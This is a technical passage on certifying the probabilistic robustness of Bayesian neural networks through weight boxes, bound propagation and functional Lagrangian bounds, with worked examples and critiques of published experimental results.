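The random draws only determine which boxes are tested. Every box that passes step 4 lies inside H, so an unlucky run can lower the bound but can't make it false. For the same reason, the width of the boxes doesn't affect validity, though wider boxes hold more probability mass and are less likely to pass. To set the width, the published pseudocode multiplies γ by the variance, but the released code uses the standard deviation.

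Whether a box counts towards the lower bound on P_safe can depend on the bounding method. Suppose the six weights of the example network have their original values as means and a standard deviation of 0.04, and that outputs up to 4 are safe. A box that extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the means lets each weight move by 0.1 and has probability mass 0.988^6, or about 0.93. Extended CROWN bounds the output by 3.83 on this box, which proves that P_safe is at least about 0.93. IBP's bound is 4.84, so IBP cannot prove the box safe. If each weight can move by δ, IBP's bound is 4(1 + δ)². This exceeds 4 for every positive δ, so IBP cannot prove any box centred on the means safe.

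### A network with two weights

The two-weight network from Batten and colleagues, ReLU(w2·ReLU(w1·x)), is small enough that we can calculate the true P_safe and compare it with the certified mass. The input is x = 1, outputs up to 1 are safe, and the weights are independent standard normals. The output is zero unless both weights are positive, so three of the four quadrants are entirely safe and contribute 0.75. In the remaining quadrant, the safe weights lie on or below the hyperbola w1·w2 = 1 and contribute 0.198. The true P_safe is therefore about 0.948.

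Suppose the algorithm uses margin 1 and happens to draw these three weight vectors:

| Draw (w1, w2) | Range of w1 | Range of w2 | Largest output | Mass if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.466 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −2 to 0 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0 | 0.298 |
| (0.8, 1.2) | −0.2 to 1.8 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 3.96 | discarded |

The first box alone certifies a probability of 0.466, less than half the true value. Any wider square around the mean would fail, because a corner would lie beyond the hyperbola. The third draw is a safe network, with output 0.96, but its box would cross the hyperbola for most margins. The box would pass only with a margin below 0.02, which would give it a probability mass of less than 0.0001.

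Boxes that fit the shape of H do much better. Two large boxes can cover the three safe quadrants almost completely. Adding the unit square, where both weights lie between 0 and 1, raises the total to 0.867. Two more boxes fit under the hyperbola, one with w1 between 0 and 0.5 and w2 between 1 and 2, and the other with the two ranges swapped. They bring the total to 0.919. Further boxes can bring it as close to 0.948 as we like, but any finite number of boxes leaves gaps along the curve.

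### Overlapping boxes

The first two boxes in the table overlap, so adding their masses would count some weights twice and give 0.764. The overlap is the box with w1 from −1 to 0 and w2 from −0.5 to 1, which has mass 0.182. Subtracting this mass once gives the correct total, 0.582.

For more boxes, let M1 be the sum of their masses, M2 the sum over all overlaps of two boxes, M3 the sum over all overlaps of three, and so on. The mass of the union is

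M1 − M2 + M3 − … .

An overlap of boxes is itself a box, so the error-function formula gives every term. The number of terms grows quickly, but we can stop early by Bonferroni's inequalities. Stopping after an even number of sums gives a lower bound on the mass of the union, and stopping after an odd number gives an upper bound. M1 − M2 is therefore a lower bound on P_safe. Wicker and colleagues used this bound in 2023, although their printed formula has the signs reversed. The bound is poor when many boxes cover the same region. For ten identical boxes of mass 0.1, M1 − M2 is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, while a single box gives 0.1.

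Overlaps become rare in large networks, because two boxes overlap only if their intervals overlap for every weight. With independent normal weights and margin 2.5, the intervals for a single weight overlap with probability 0.9996. Two randomly drawn boxes therefore overlap about two thirds of the time with 1,000 weights, but about 2 percent with 10,000.

The 2020 algorithm merges overlapping boxes before adding up their masses. This is valid only if the merged region contains nothing outside the original boxes, but the union of two overlapping boxes is rarely a box. Batten and colleagues found that the released code merges the intervals for each weight separately, computes the probability of each merged set, and multiplies these probabilities across the weights. The code therefore also counts combinations that take one weight from one box and another from a different box, which the algorithm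 never checked.

The error can be large in the two-weight network. Suppose one safe box has w1 in [0, 0.5] and w2 in [0, 2], and another has these ranges swapped. Together they have mass 0.146. Merging each weight's intervals gives the square [0, 2] × [0, 2], whose mass of 0.228 is more than that of all safe weights in the quadrant. The square includes the weights (2, 2), whose output is 4. Boxes that don't overlap can also cause this error. With N separate boxes and n weights, the code can count as many as N^n combinations of their intervals.

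Batten and colleagues asked two machine learning experts to review this part of the code without suggesting that anything was wrong, and both found the same error. The method in the 2020 paper is correct, but the paper's reported P_safe values are too high.

### Correlated weights

If the posterior has a full covariance matrix, the mass of a box is no longer a product of separate probabilities. For instance, if the two weights in Batten and colleagues' network were always equal, the square from −1 to 1 would hold 0.683 of the mass instead of 0.466.

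Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating the mass in such cases by drawing weights from the posterior and counting how many fall in the safe boxes. The boxes are still certain to be safe, but the estimate of their mass has sampling error, so the bound on P_safe holds only with some statistical confidence. Wicker and colleagues also suggest centring the boxes on the same draws. Each safe box then contains at least one draw, however narrow it is, so the result is in effect a count of the sampled networks that passed the check.

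For a normal posterior and a box centred on its mean, Šidák's inequality guarantees that the product of the probabilities that each weight lies in its interval is never more than the true probability of the box, whatever the correlations between weights.

### Upper bounds from unsafe boxes

The weights outside H are unsafe, so P_safe is 1 minus their probability mass. If we find non-overlapping boxes that contain only unsafe weights, subtracting their masses from 1 gives an upper bound on P_safe.

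A network is unsafe if it fails for even one input, so proving it unsafe doesn't require propagating all of T. The 2023 algorithm attacks the sampled network to find an input on which it fails, then propagates that input together with the weight box. If the output bounds lie entirely outside S, every network in the box fails on this input. The resulting probability bound is valid whichever input the attack returns, though a weak attack makes it looser.

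For example, suppose the algorithm samples a version of the example network whose output weights are 1.4 instead of 1, and the safe limit is again 2.5. At the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the output is 2.8. If every weight can move by up to 0.05, the output at this input is still at least 2·1.35·0.95 = 2.565, so the whole box is unsafe.

In the two-weight network, all weights with w1 and w2 both above 1 are unsafe, and they have mass 0.025. Two more unsafe boxes, in which one weight exceeds 2 and the other lies between 0.5 and 1, add 0.007. Together with the lower bound from the safe boxes, this gives

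0.919 ≤ P_safe ≤ 0.968.

The gap is the mass of the weights that the boxes have not classified as either safe or unsafe.

Upper bounds can also show that a network is suitably uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Wicker and colleagues propose treating each class in turn as the safe one. If the upper bound on P_safe is low for every class, no class is predicted throughout T by most of the posterior's networks.

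### Posteriors made of samples

If the posterior is a list of N weight vectors from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, each vector has a probability, usually 1/N, so the margin around it can be zero. Each box then contains a single network with fixed weights, which any ordinary verifier can check. If a verifier proves 450 of 500 networks safe and attacks find failures in 30 others, P_safe lies between 0.90 and 0.94.

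Different samples never overlap, so no correction is needed. On collision-avoidance networks, Wicker and colleagues took an average of 0.073 seconds to compute the bounds for posteriors of this kind, compared with 0.544 seconds for Gaussian ones.

The guarantee covers only the networks on the list, which is enough if the deployed system uses exactly these networks for its predictions. The guarantee doesn't extend to the continuous distribution they were sampled from, because the verifier never checked the weights between the samples.

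### The statistical alternative

A year before the box-sampling algorithm, *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that needs no weight boxes. The method samples networks and estimates the failure probability p as the share that fail verification over T.

Under one definition of failure, a network fails if some input in T changes its class probabilities by more than a chosen amount from their values at a reference input. Under a second definition, the predicted class is also drawn at random from these probabilities, so safety is low wherever the classes are about equally likely.

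The user chooses a maximum error θ and a probability γ that the estimate misses by more than θ. By the Chernoff bound, it is enough to verify

n > log(2/γ) / (2θ²)

networks. With θ and γ both at 0.05, that means 738 networks. Since each one is a full verification problem, Cardelli and colleagues also use Massart's bounds, which require fewer samples when p is close to 0 or 1. These bounds depend on the unknown p, so the method computes a confidence interval for p after every draw and stops as soon as it has enough samples. If 0.01 of γ is set aside for the interval, and the interval lies below 0.05, about 195 networks are enough.

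The number of samples needed does not depend on how many weights the network has. Each sampled network also has fixed weights, so the verifier avoids the products of unknowns that loosen bounds over weight boxes. Reducing γ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the Chernoff number only from 738 to 2,902, so the chance of an unlucky sample is a modest drawback in most applications. Greater precision requires more samples, and reducing θ to 0.01 with γ at 0.05 takes 18,445. An incomplete verifier will also fail to prove some safe networks safe, which makes the method overestimate the failure probability.

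Unlike a list of verified samples, weight boxes can also be reused if the posterior changes, because they remain safe and only their probability masses need recomputing. Wicker and colleagues report that Lechner and colleagues used sets of safe weights to modify a controller's posterior so that only safe weights kept any probability.

Neither approach corrects for a poorly fitted posterior. Suppose the exact posterior for the two-weight network is standard normal, but a variational fit gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.5. The square from −1 to 1 still contains the same safe networks, but its certified mass rises from 0.466 to 0.911. The higher figure is correct for predictions that use the fitted posterior, but it overstates the mass of those networks under the exact posterior.

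## How much probability do the certified weight sets cover?

In the two-weight network, five safe boxes covered a probability of 0.919 out of a possible 0.948. Boxes cover far less in a network with thousands of weights, because a network lies inside a box only if every weight lies inside its interval.

### The ceiling on a single box

Suppose the posterior makes the weights independent and normal. An interval that extends k standard deviations either side of a weight's mean contains that weight with probability

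p(k) = erf(k/√2),

which is 0.9973 for k = 3. No other interval of the same width contains more. A box with margin k over n weights therefore holds at most p(k)^n of the posterior.

| Margin | 1,000 weights | 100,000 weights | 1,000,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 × 10^−6 | below 10^−500 | below 10^−5,000 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 4 × 10^−118 | below 10^−1,000 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.0018 | 3 × 10^−28 |
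| 5 | 0.9994 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 6 | above 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.998 |

The probabilities are low because a single weight outside its interval puts the whole network outside the box. At margin 3, an average of 2.7 weights in every 1,000 fall outside theirs.

Most boxes have a probability mass well below the ceiling because the box-sampling algorithm centres them on random draws instead of the mean. The difference between two independent draws of a weight has a standard deviation √2 times the weight's own, so the average mass of a randomly centred box is p(k/√2)^n. With 1,000 weights and margin 4, this average is 0.009, compared with 0.94 for a box centred on the mean.

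Adding more boxes helps very little. N boxes hold at most N·p(k)^n of the posterior probability, so covering half of it at margin 3 takes at least 8 boxes with 1,000 weights and about 275 billion with 10,000. Batten and colleagues conclude from this argument that the number of boxes would have to grow exponentially with the number of weights. Wicker and colleagues instead state in their 2023 preprint that it needs to grow only with the square of the number of hidden neurons. For boxes with a fixed margin, the formula supports exponential growth.

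A wider margin is much more effective. A box centred on the mean needs a margin of 3.4 to hold half of the posterior over a thousand weights, 5.0 over a million and 6.2 over a billion. So a single box could cover most of the posterior even in a large network, if bound propagation could prove such a wide box safe.

### Why wide boxes fail

A box contains its corners, where every weight has moved as far as it can. Consider a neuron with m incoming values, all equal to h, whose weights have standard deviation σ. If all the weights move by kσ in the same direction, the pre-activation shifts by kσ·m·h. In a random draw, some weights move up and others down, and the shift has a standard deviation of only σ·h·√m. The worst case is therefore

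k·√m

times a typical shift. For k = 5 and m = 512, the ratio is about 113.

With h = 0.5 and σ = 0.01, for example, a typical shift is 0.11, while the worst case in the box is 12.8. The probability that a random draw reaches a tenth of the worst case is about 10^−29. But a proof about the box must cover every point in it, including the corner where the worst case occurs. If that corner is unsafe, the box cannot be certified, however tight the bounds are.

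The effect already appears in the example network with six weights. If each weight can move by up to δ, every network in the box satisfies y ≤ 2.5 for δ up to 0.079. Each weight has a standard deviation of 0.04, so the box extends 1.98 standard deviations either side of the mean and holds 0.75 of the posterior probability. The true P_safe is above 0.999. At each of the two worst inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), the output has a mean of about 2.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.10, so 2.5 is more than four standard deviations away. Exact bounds on the best box of this shape therefore miss about a quarter of the probability.

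The probability that the box covers depends strongly on the spread of the posterior. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the same box has a margin of 3.96 and holds 0.9995 of the posterior probability. With a standard deviation of 0.08, the margin is 0.99 and the box holds only 0.10.

### The first experiments and their correction

Wicker and colleagues' 2020 experiments included a BNN for vertical collision avoidance (VCAS), which advises a pilot whether to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The network had four inputs, 512 hidden neurons and nine advisories to choose from, and it was right on 91 percent of test cases. Of the four properties checked, two required the network to give a particular advisory throughout a region of inputs, and the other two required it never to give a particular advisory within a region.

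With 9,000 to 10,500 boxes, the reported lower bounds for the first two properties were 0.974 and 0.970 with IBP, and 0.980 and 0.987 with LBP. For the other two, both methods gave 0.9999 with 2,000 boxes. LBP took about five times as long, 723 seconds compared with 136 seconds for the first property.

These probabilities are unreliable because the released code merged the boxes' intervals separately for each weight. This can greatly overstate the probability in a network of this size, which has 7,177 weights and biases. Suppose 2,000 randomly centred boxes with margin 2.5 all pass. For a typical weight, the 2,000 intervals together extend almost six standard deviations either side of the mean. Multiplying the probabilities of these merged intervals gives more than 0.999, but the boxes' true combined mass is below 10^−35.

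The comparison between IBP and LBP is less affected because both used the same code. It suggests that LBP proved more boxes safe, but the sizes of the differences mean little. The corrected results from Batten and colleagues cover only image classifiers, so they cannot replace the VCAS figures.

Wicker and colleagues had reported that, for handwritten digits, the bound for a network with two layers of 512 neurons was within 5 percent of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. After the correction, the same method certified an average P_safe of 22 percent on this network, using the best margin from a grid search. The network classifies 82 percent of images correctly.

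### Boxes that adapt

A fixed margin suits some images and not others, so Batten and colleagues adjust the size of each box. Their first method, Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE), starts with a narrow box around a sampled weight vector. Each time the box passes the check, PIE widens it by another step, and it keeps the last box that passed.

In the two-weight network, the draw (−1, 0.5) with margin 1 gave a box of mass 0.298. If PIE widens this box in steps of 0.25, the box reaches a margin of 1.5, where w1 ranges from −2.5 to 0.5 and w2 from −1 to 2. The largest output then equals the safe limit of 1, and the mass is 0.561.

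The second method, Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE), also changes the box's shape. It computes the gradient of the safety score at the original input with respect to each weight, and extends each weight's interval further in whichever direction makes the output safer. If the gradient is zero, as it is for weights that feed a neuron that is off, GIE extends the interval further in both directions.

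A safe symmetric box around the draw (0.8, 1.2) holds less than 0.0001 of the posterior. Lowering either weight makes the network safer, so a box that extends 0.019 upwards and 1.9 downwards is also safe, and it holds 0.43 of the posterior. This box is far more lopsided than GIE's usually are. In one of the experiments, GIE extended the favoured side only 1.2 times as far as the other.

Lopsided boxes also have a higher ceiling. If every interval extends three standard deviations on one side and without limit on the other, each weight is half as likely to fall outside its interval, and the ceiling for 1,000 weights rises from 0.067 to 0.26.

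Batten and colleagues prove that PIE and GIE do at least as well as fixed boxes that start from the same draws and initial box. GIE doesn't always beat PIE, because a box that extends too far on the favoured side can reach unsafe weights. In their tests, each of the three methods was allowed the same number of LBP runs per image. The table shows the average certified P_safe. The last network in the table classifies small colour photographs, and the others classify handwritten digits.

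| Hidden layers | Accuracy | Pixel change | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 96% | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| 1 × 256 | 94% | 0.025 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| 1 × 512 | 94% | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 256 | 92% | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 × 512 | 82% | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 × 1,024 | 68% | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 × 50 | 96% | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
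| 2 × 150 | 92% | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| Convolutional | 72% | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

Adaptive boxes more than doubled the bound on the networks with one hidden layer. They helped much less on most of the deeper ones and not at all on the largest, which has almost 1.9 million weights. Computing the gradients added at most 3.3 percent to the running time.

The input changes in the lower rows are tiny. A pixel change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, and the convolutional network was tested with no input change. Weight uncertainty alone lowers that network's bound to 35.6 percent, although only its last three layers have uncertain weights.

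### Why the bound is often close to 0 or 1

On the 1 × 256 network, 89 percent of the correctly classified images had a certified P_safe either above 99.9 percent or below 0.1 percent. The ceiling helps explain this. For a network with about 204,000 weights, a box centred on the mean holds 0.1 percent of the posterior at a margin of 4.1 and 99.9 percent at a margin of 5.9. The bound is therefore practically zero when the widest safe box for an image has a margin below 4.1, and practically one when the margin is above 5.9.

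In so many dimensions, a modest increase in interval width can decide whether the bound is useful. On the digit networks, PIE's bound took 8 steps to rise noticeably above zero and at most 13 to reach its final value. For one colour photograph, GIE raised the bound from 36.5 to 97.8 percent by extending the favoured side of each interval by an extra fifth.

### Very narrow posteriors

The first six networks in the table come from the 2020 paper, and Batten and colleagues note that these networks' weights have standard deviations of only about 0.00001. Each first-layer neuron has 784 inputs between 0 and 1, so a random draw of the weights typically shifts its pre-activation by at most 0.0003. Within a box with margin 5, the shift is at most 0.04. Networks drawn from such a posterior are almost identical, so certifying a high P_safe is close to proving that a single network is robust.

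Batten and colleagues therefore trained the 2 × 50 and 2 × 150 networks with standard deviations of about 0.001. The same worst case can then reach 3.9, a hundred times as much. These two networks also resisted attacks better than the six older ones. With pixel changes of 0.05, they classified 70 and 54 percent of images correctly, compared with 0 to 42 percent for the older networks. The bounds of 71.8 and 56.4 percent are the best evidence in the table that weight boxes can handle real uncertainty, but the networks have only about 42,000 and 142,000 weights.

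For most networks, the certified values remained below estimates from sampling. Those estimates came from drawing 50 networks per image and checking each with IBP, which can fail to verify a safe network, so the true gap may be larger. Batten and colleagues expect larger networks to be harder because a single large box becomes more important as the number of weights grows, and bound propagation becomes looser as the method depends on it more.

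### Results above the ceiling

The largest experiment in the 2023 preprint by Wicker and colleagues concerns horizontal collision avoidance (HCAS), where the advisories are left or right turns. It uses 40 BNNs, each covering part of the problem. The researchers divided the whole input space into 1,812,315 cells and computed lower and upper bounds on P_safe for each one, which took 61 hours on parallel hardware.

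They report that P_safe is above 0.98 in 74.0 percent of the cells and below 0.05 in 20.6 percent. The weakest results are for strong left and strong right turns, where 53 and 55 percent of the cells count as safe. Since the system's accuracy is 92 percent, they conclude that roughly 18 percent of its decisions are correct but not robust.

These results are incompatible with the settings given for them. Each network has four inputs, 125 hidden neurons and five outputs, which makes 1,255 weights and biases. The posterior is an independent Gaussian, and the method uses five boxes with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. Five such boxes can hold at most

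5 × 0.98758^1,255 ≈ 8 × 10^−7

of the posterior, less than one millionth. Overlaps would only lower the total. The boxes therefore cannot establish a lower bound of 0.98. Nor can they establish an upper bound of 0.05, which would require unsafe boxes that hold 95 percent of the posterior.

The preprint's introduction gives a higher parameter count, about 5,000, which would lower the ceiling further. The ceiling does not apply to a posterior made of samples, but the experiment's reported running times are for Gaussian posteriors, so a sample-based posterior doesn't explain the figures either.

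A second experiment in the preprint has the same problem. A network with 100 hidden neurons predicts the strength of concrete from eight measurements, and the experiment uses ten boxes and a margin of 2. With 1,001 weights and biases, the ten boxes can hold at most 6 × 10^−20 of the posterior. Yet the reported P_safe typically stays above 0.7 for input changes up to about 0.03.

So either the settings or the results must differ from what the preprint describes. The error that Batten and colleagues found is in the code for the 2020 paper. Their correction does not cover the preprint, which has separate code. Until someone recomputes the HCAS figures, they are not good evidence that weight boxes can certify a complete control system.

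The version that Wicker and colleagues published in 2024 replaces the large HCAS table with averages over 1,000 test inputs for a single network design. It reports a lower bound of 0.8 on P_safe from a single box, among other results. This is within the ceiling if the margin is at least 3.75. The network was trained with the worst-case likelihood from Wicker's earlier work, which favours weights with tight interval bounds.

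This kind of training made a large difference on handwritten digits too. With the ordinary likelihood, the method certified only low values of P_safe, even for pixel changes of 0.001, whereas the worst-case likelihood gave useful bounds for changes of up to 0.1. When the researchers varied the size of the network, bounds for ordinary posteriors stayed above 0.7 with one hidden layer but were much weaker in deeper networks. For posteriors trained with the worst-case likelihood, the bounds began to fall only in wide networks with three layers, even though the pixel changes were 30 times as large.

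Bayes by Backprop consistently gave lower bounds than the other two methods for approximating the posterior. Wicker and colleagues suggest that its posteriors are wider, so boxes with the same margin contain larger changes to the weights. If so, a method that produces more uncertain posteriors gets a worse certificate even when its typical networks are just as safe.

### Restricting the posterior to safe weights

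Instead of measuring how much of the posterior is safe, an engineer can discard the rest. If W is a set of safe weights, the restricted posterior is

p(w | D) / Prob(W) for w in W, and 0 elsewhere.

Every network drawn from it is safe, so P_safe is 1 even if W held only a tiny share of the original posterior.

Restricting the posterior to W may change each weight's distribution only slightly, even if W holds a tiny share of the probability. For an independent Gaussian posterior over a million weights, a box that extends three standard deviations either side of each weight's mean holds less than 10^−1,000 of the probability. But the restriction acts on each weight separately, and it reduces each weight's standard deviation by only 1.3 percent. Each weight can also be drawn from its own interval, so there is no need to draw whole networks repeatedly until one falls inside the box.

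But the box must still pass the safety check, and its worst corner is as bad as before. If only a margin of 0.1 passes, each weight keeps about 6 percent of its original standard deviation, so most of the posterior's uncertainty is gone. The restricted network is safe but no longer gives the warnings that make a BNN attractive. It is also a different model from the one that Bayes' rule produced, so its predictions need testing again.

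### Controllers that run indefinitely

Lechner and colleagues introduced this restriction in 2021 for BNNs that control a machine or vehicle. A controller may draw new weights at every step, so even a small probability of drawing an unsafe network becomes a large risk over many steps. If each draw is safe with probability 0.99, the probability that 1,000 independent draws are all safe is about 0.00004. A Gaussian posterior gives every region of weight space some probability, so if the controller runs indefinitely, an unsafe draw is practically certain unless the controller excludes unsafe weights.

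According to Zeng, Yang and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers* (2023), Lechner and colleagues start with a narrow weight box and widen it step by step. For each width, they train a second neural network to describe an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave as long as the controller's weights stay in the box. A mixed-integer solver then checks the invariant. The method works in discrete time steps, and the solver limits it to small networks. It also cannot reuse work from narrower boxes to find the invariant for a wider one.

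Zeng and colleagues separate the safety of the system from the search for weights, and work in continuous time.

1. They take the network with the posterior's mean weights and fit a polynomial p(x) to its control signal, where x is the state of the system.
2. They look for the largest γ such that the system stays safe whenever the control signal lies between p(x) − γ and p(x) + γ.
3. They draw weights from the posterior, build a box around each draw, and check that every network in the box keeps its signal within this band for every state in the domain.
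4. They collect the boxes that pass.

Step 2 uses a barrier certificate, a function B(x) that is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. If B increases whenever it equals zero, it can never become negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. One certificate covers every signal in the band, so the controller may keep changing its weights within the safe set, provided they change continuously.

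This division makes the third step an ordinary bounding problem over inputs and weights, and each new box adds to the earlier ones. On a series of linear systems, Zeng and colleagues report larger safe sets than Lechner and colleagues found. On nonlinear control tasks, the safe sets held up to 95 percent of the posterior, even for a system with seven state variables. The ceiling implies that a single box can hold 95 percent of an independent Gaussian over 1,000 weights only if its margin is at least 4.05. Results like this therefore depend on networks that are small or tolerate large weight changes.

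Restricting the posterior also makes strict safety targets easier to meet. Zeng and colleagues cite an autonomous-driving requirement of about one failure in 100 million over a planning period. Without restriction, a box over 1,000 independent weights would need a margin of about 6.8 to certify even a single draw to that level.

### Predicting how a system moves

A BNN can also model the system itself, predicting the next state from the current state and the control signal. The quantity of interest is then usually the reach-avoid probability, the probability that the system reaches a goal within a given number of steps without entering an unsafe region on the way. Wicker and others developed bounds on this probability in 2021, using a recursive algorithm that works over the state space.

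The recursion runs backwards from the goal. It divides the state space into cells and gives goal cells the value 1 and unsafe cells the value 0. For any other cell, it bounds the next state for each weight box, finds the lowest value among the cells the system could enter, and multiplies that value by the box's probability. Adding these products over non-overlapping boxes, and counting zero for weights outside them, gives a lower bound on the probability of success from that cell with one more step allowed.

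If the model draws new weights at every step, the upper limit on the covered probability applies at each step. A box with margin 4 over 1,000 weights contains at most 0.939 of the posterior probability. Even if every network in the box moves the system safely towards the goal, the guaranteed probability of success over 20 steps is at most 0.939^20, or about 0.28.

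## How can the average prediction of a Bayesian network be bounded?

Most BNNs output only the average over the posterior, whereas a controller that draws new weights at every step acts on one network at a time. For these BNNs, the average must therefore be safe. Decision robustness requires that, for every input in T, the mean output lies in the safe set S or, for a classifier, the correct class has the highest average probability.

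The average prediction can be safe even if most of the networks being averaged are not. Suppose again that y = w·x, with w standard normal and x in [−1, 1], and that outputs between −0.1 and 0.1 are safe. The mean output is 0 for every x, so decision robustness holds. But a single network is safe for all inputs only if its w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so P_safe is 0.08.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose there are two classes and, for every input in T, 60 percent of the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.51, while the other 40 percent give it 0.1. P_safe is then 0.6, but the average probability of the correct class is about 0.35, so the BNN predicts the wrong class.

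### Averaging over weight boxes

Wicker and colleagues bound the average with weight boxes that do not overlap. For each box J_i, bound propagation gives a lower limit m_i and an upper limit M_i on the probability of class c, valid for every input in T and every network in the box. If the boxes have posterior masses P(J_i) and together cover a mass P, the average probability of class c lies between

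Σ P(J_i)·m_i and Σ P(J_i)·M_i + (1 − P).

The term 1 − P accounts for the weights outside the boxes, which could give class c any probability from 0 to 1. For example, if one box contains 0.93 of the posterior probability and the probability of class c within it is between 0.90 and 0.98, the average lies between 0.84 and 0.98. Every box contributes to the bounds, including those that would fail a safety check.

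Proving that class c beats class j requires the lower bound for c to exceed the upper bound for j. The lower bound is never more than P, and the upper bound is never less than 1 − P. The boxes must therefore cover more than half of the posterior, however tight the output bounds are, which is difficult in a large network. The bound of 0.81 for the speed-limit sign requires boxes that hold at least 81 percent of the posterior. The traffic-sign network has 471,000 parameters, so if its posterior is an independent Gaussian, a single box needs a margin of just over 5 standard deviations to hold that much.

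For regression, Wicker and colleagues state that the bound follows in the same way, with the network's output in place of the class probability. But a finite number of boxes never covers a whole Gaussian posterior, and a regression output has no smallest or largest possible value, so the term for the uncovered weights is infinite and the bound runs from minus infinity to infinity. The formula gives this result even when the uncovered weights hardly affect the mean. In the example y = w·x, weights beyond ±3 have mass 0.0027 and change the mean by at most 0.009. The bound does work for a posterior made of samples, which leaves no weights uncovered, or for a network whose outputs have known limits.

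Even with full coverage, the bound is still loose because each box can have a different worst input. For y = w·x, positive weights give the lowest output at x = −1 and negative weights at x = 1. As the boxes shrink, the lower bound from the covered weights approaches −E|w|, about −0.80, although the mean is 0 at every input. One can avoid this looseness by computing a linear function of x for each box, averaging these functions, and only then finding the worst input.

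### Multipliers that are functions

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You’re Unsure*, bound the average without dividing up the weights. They treat the values in each layer as random and choose a function λ of those values. For a network with one hidden layer, let z be its pre-activations. Adding and subtracting λ(z) leaves the average output unchanged:

E[y] = E[y − λ(z)] + E[λ(z)].

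An average is never more than a maximum, so for every input in T

E[y] ≤ max over z of {E[y | z] − λ(z)} + max over x in T of E[λ(z) | x].

Here E[y | z] is the average output when the pre-activations are z, and z ranges over a box that contains all its possible values. A deeper network has one such function and one extra maximum per layer.

The name "functional Lagrangian" comes from Lagrangian duality, which gives each constraint its own multiplier. Here the constraints link the probability distributions of neighbouring layers. Each value a layer can take has its own constraint, so the multipliers together form a function.

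The bound holds for any λ and is exact for the best choice, λ(z) = E[y | z]. With this choice, the first maximum is zero and the second is the largest average output over T. In a deeper network, the best function for each layer is the expected final result given that layer's values. Computing these functions is as hard as the original problem, so Berrada and colleagues choose simpler ones and improve their coefficients by gradient steps.

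Linear multipliers are the easiest to use. Take the example network with the same Gaussian posterior as before (standard deviation 0.04), but cut off at 2.5 standard deviations, so that each weight moves by at most 0.1. The output weights average 1, so E[y | z] = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), and both pre-activations lie in [−2.2, 2.2]. With λ(z) = z1/2 + z2/2, each neuron adds at most

max (ReLU(z) − z/2) = 1.1,

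and the average of λ is x1, which is at most 1. The total is 3.2, the best that linear multipliers can do here. Extended CROWN bounds every network in this box by 3.83. The functional Lagrangian improves on this because it uses the average weights everywhere except in the range of z, which still depends on the worst ones.

Classification needs an extra step because the softmax is not linear. Berrada and colleagues solve the problem for the last layer exactly, in time proportional to 3^d for d classes. This is manageable for ten classes, where 3^d is 59,049, but not for 100, where it is about 5 × 10^47.

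The paper's example reduces to bounding the average of e^(−X), where X follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, truncated to [0, 1]. The worst-case bound is 1, and the paper reports a bound of 0.37 using a linear multiplier. This figure is wrong because the calculation takes the mean of X to be 1, but truncation lowers it to 0.54. With the correct mean, the bound is 0.66, which is still much tighter than the worst case and close to the true average of 0.61.

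### Results for dropout and Bayesian networks

A dropout network switches off randomly chosen neurons for each prediction and averages many predictions. Berrada and colleagues tested whether dropout networks and BNNs reliably assign low confidence to unfamiliar images, even after small changes to each pixel. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random ordinary one, which is 50 percent for a detector that guesses.

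For a BNN trained on handwritten digits, with pixel changes of 0.01, the functional Lagrangian raised the guaranteed AUC from 55.4 percent with bound propagation alone to 65.0 percent. For the largest dropout network, which classified colour photographs, it raised the guarantee from 0 to 29.5 percent with pixel changes of 0.001. Attacks on that network lowered the AUC only to 67.4 percent, so its true worst-case AUC lies between 29.5 and 67.4 percent. Because guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent, the bound doesn't prove that this network's detector beats guessing.

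They also certified the predictions of six digit-classifying BNNs from the 2020 work on weight boxes. The table shows the share of 500 test images certified for five of them.

| Hidden layers | Pixel change | LBP | Functional Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 57.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% |
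| 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% |

LBP took about 17 seconds, and the method added almost nine minutes. These BNNs are an easy test of weight uncertainty because their posteriors are very narrow.

### What truncation discards

The functional Lagrangian requires a finite range for every layer, but weights with a Gaussian posterior are unbounded. Berrada and colleagues therefore cut off each weight's distribution at three standard deviations. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) object in *BNN-DP* that this can discard nearly all of the posterior. They calculate that only 0.1 percent remains for a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons. With one input and one output, such a network has 2,497 weights and biases. Each has a 0.9973 probability of falling within the cutoff, and 0.9973^2,497 is about 0.001.

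The averages over the full and the truncated posterior may still be close, because the cut-off barely changes each weight's own distribution. But the method does not prove this. For class probabilities, a guarantee that covers only 0.1 percent of the posterior leaves the full average almost unrestricted.

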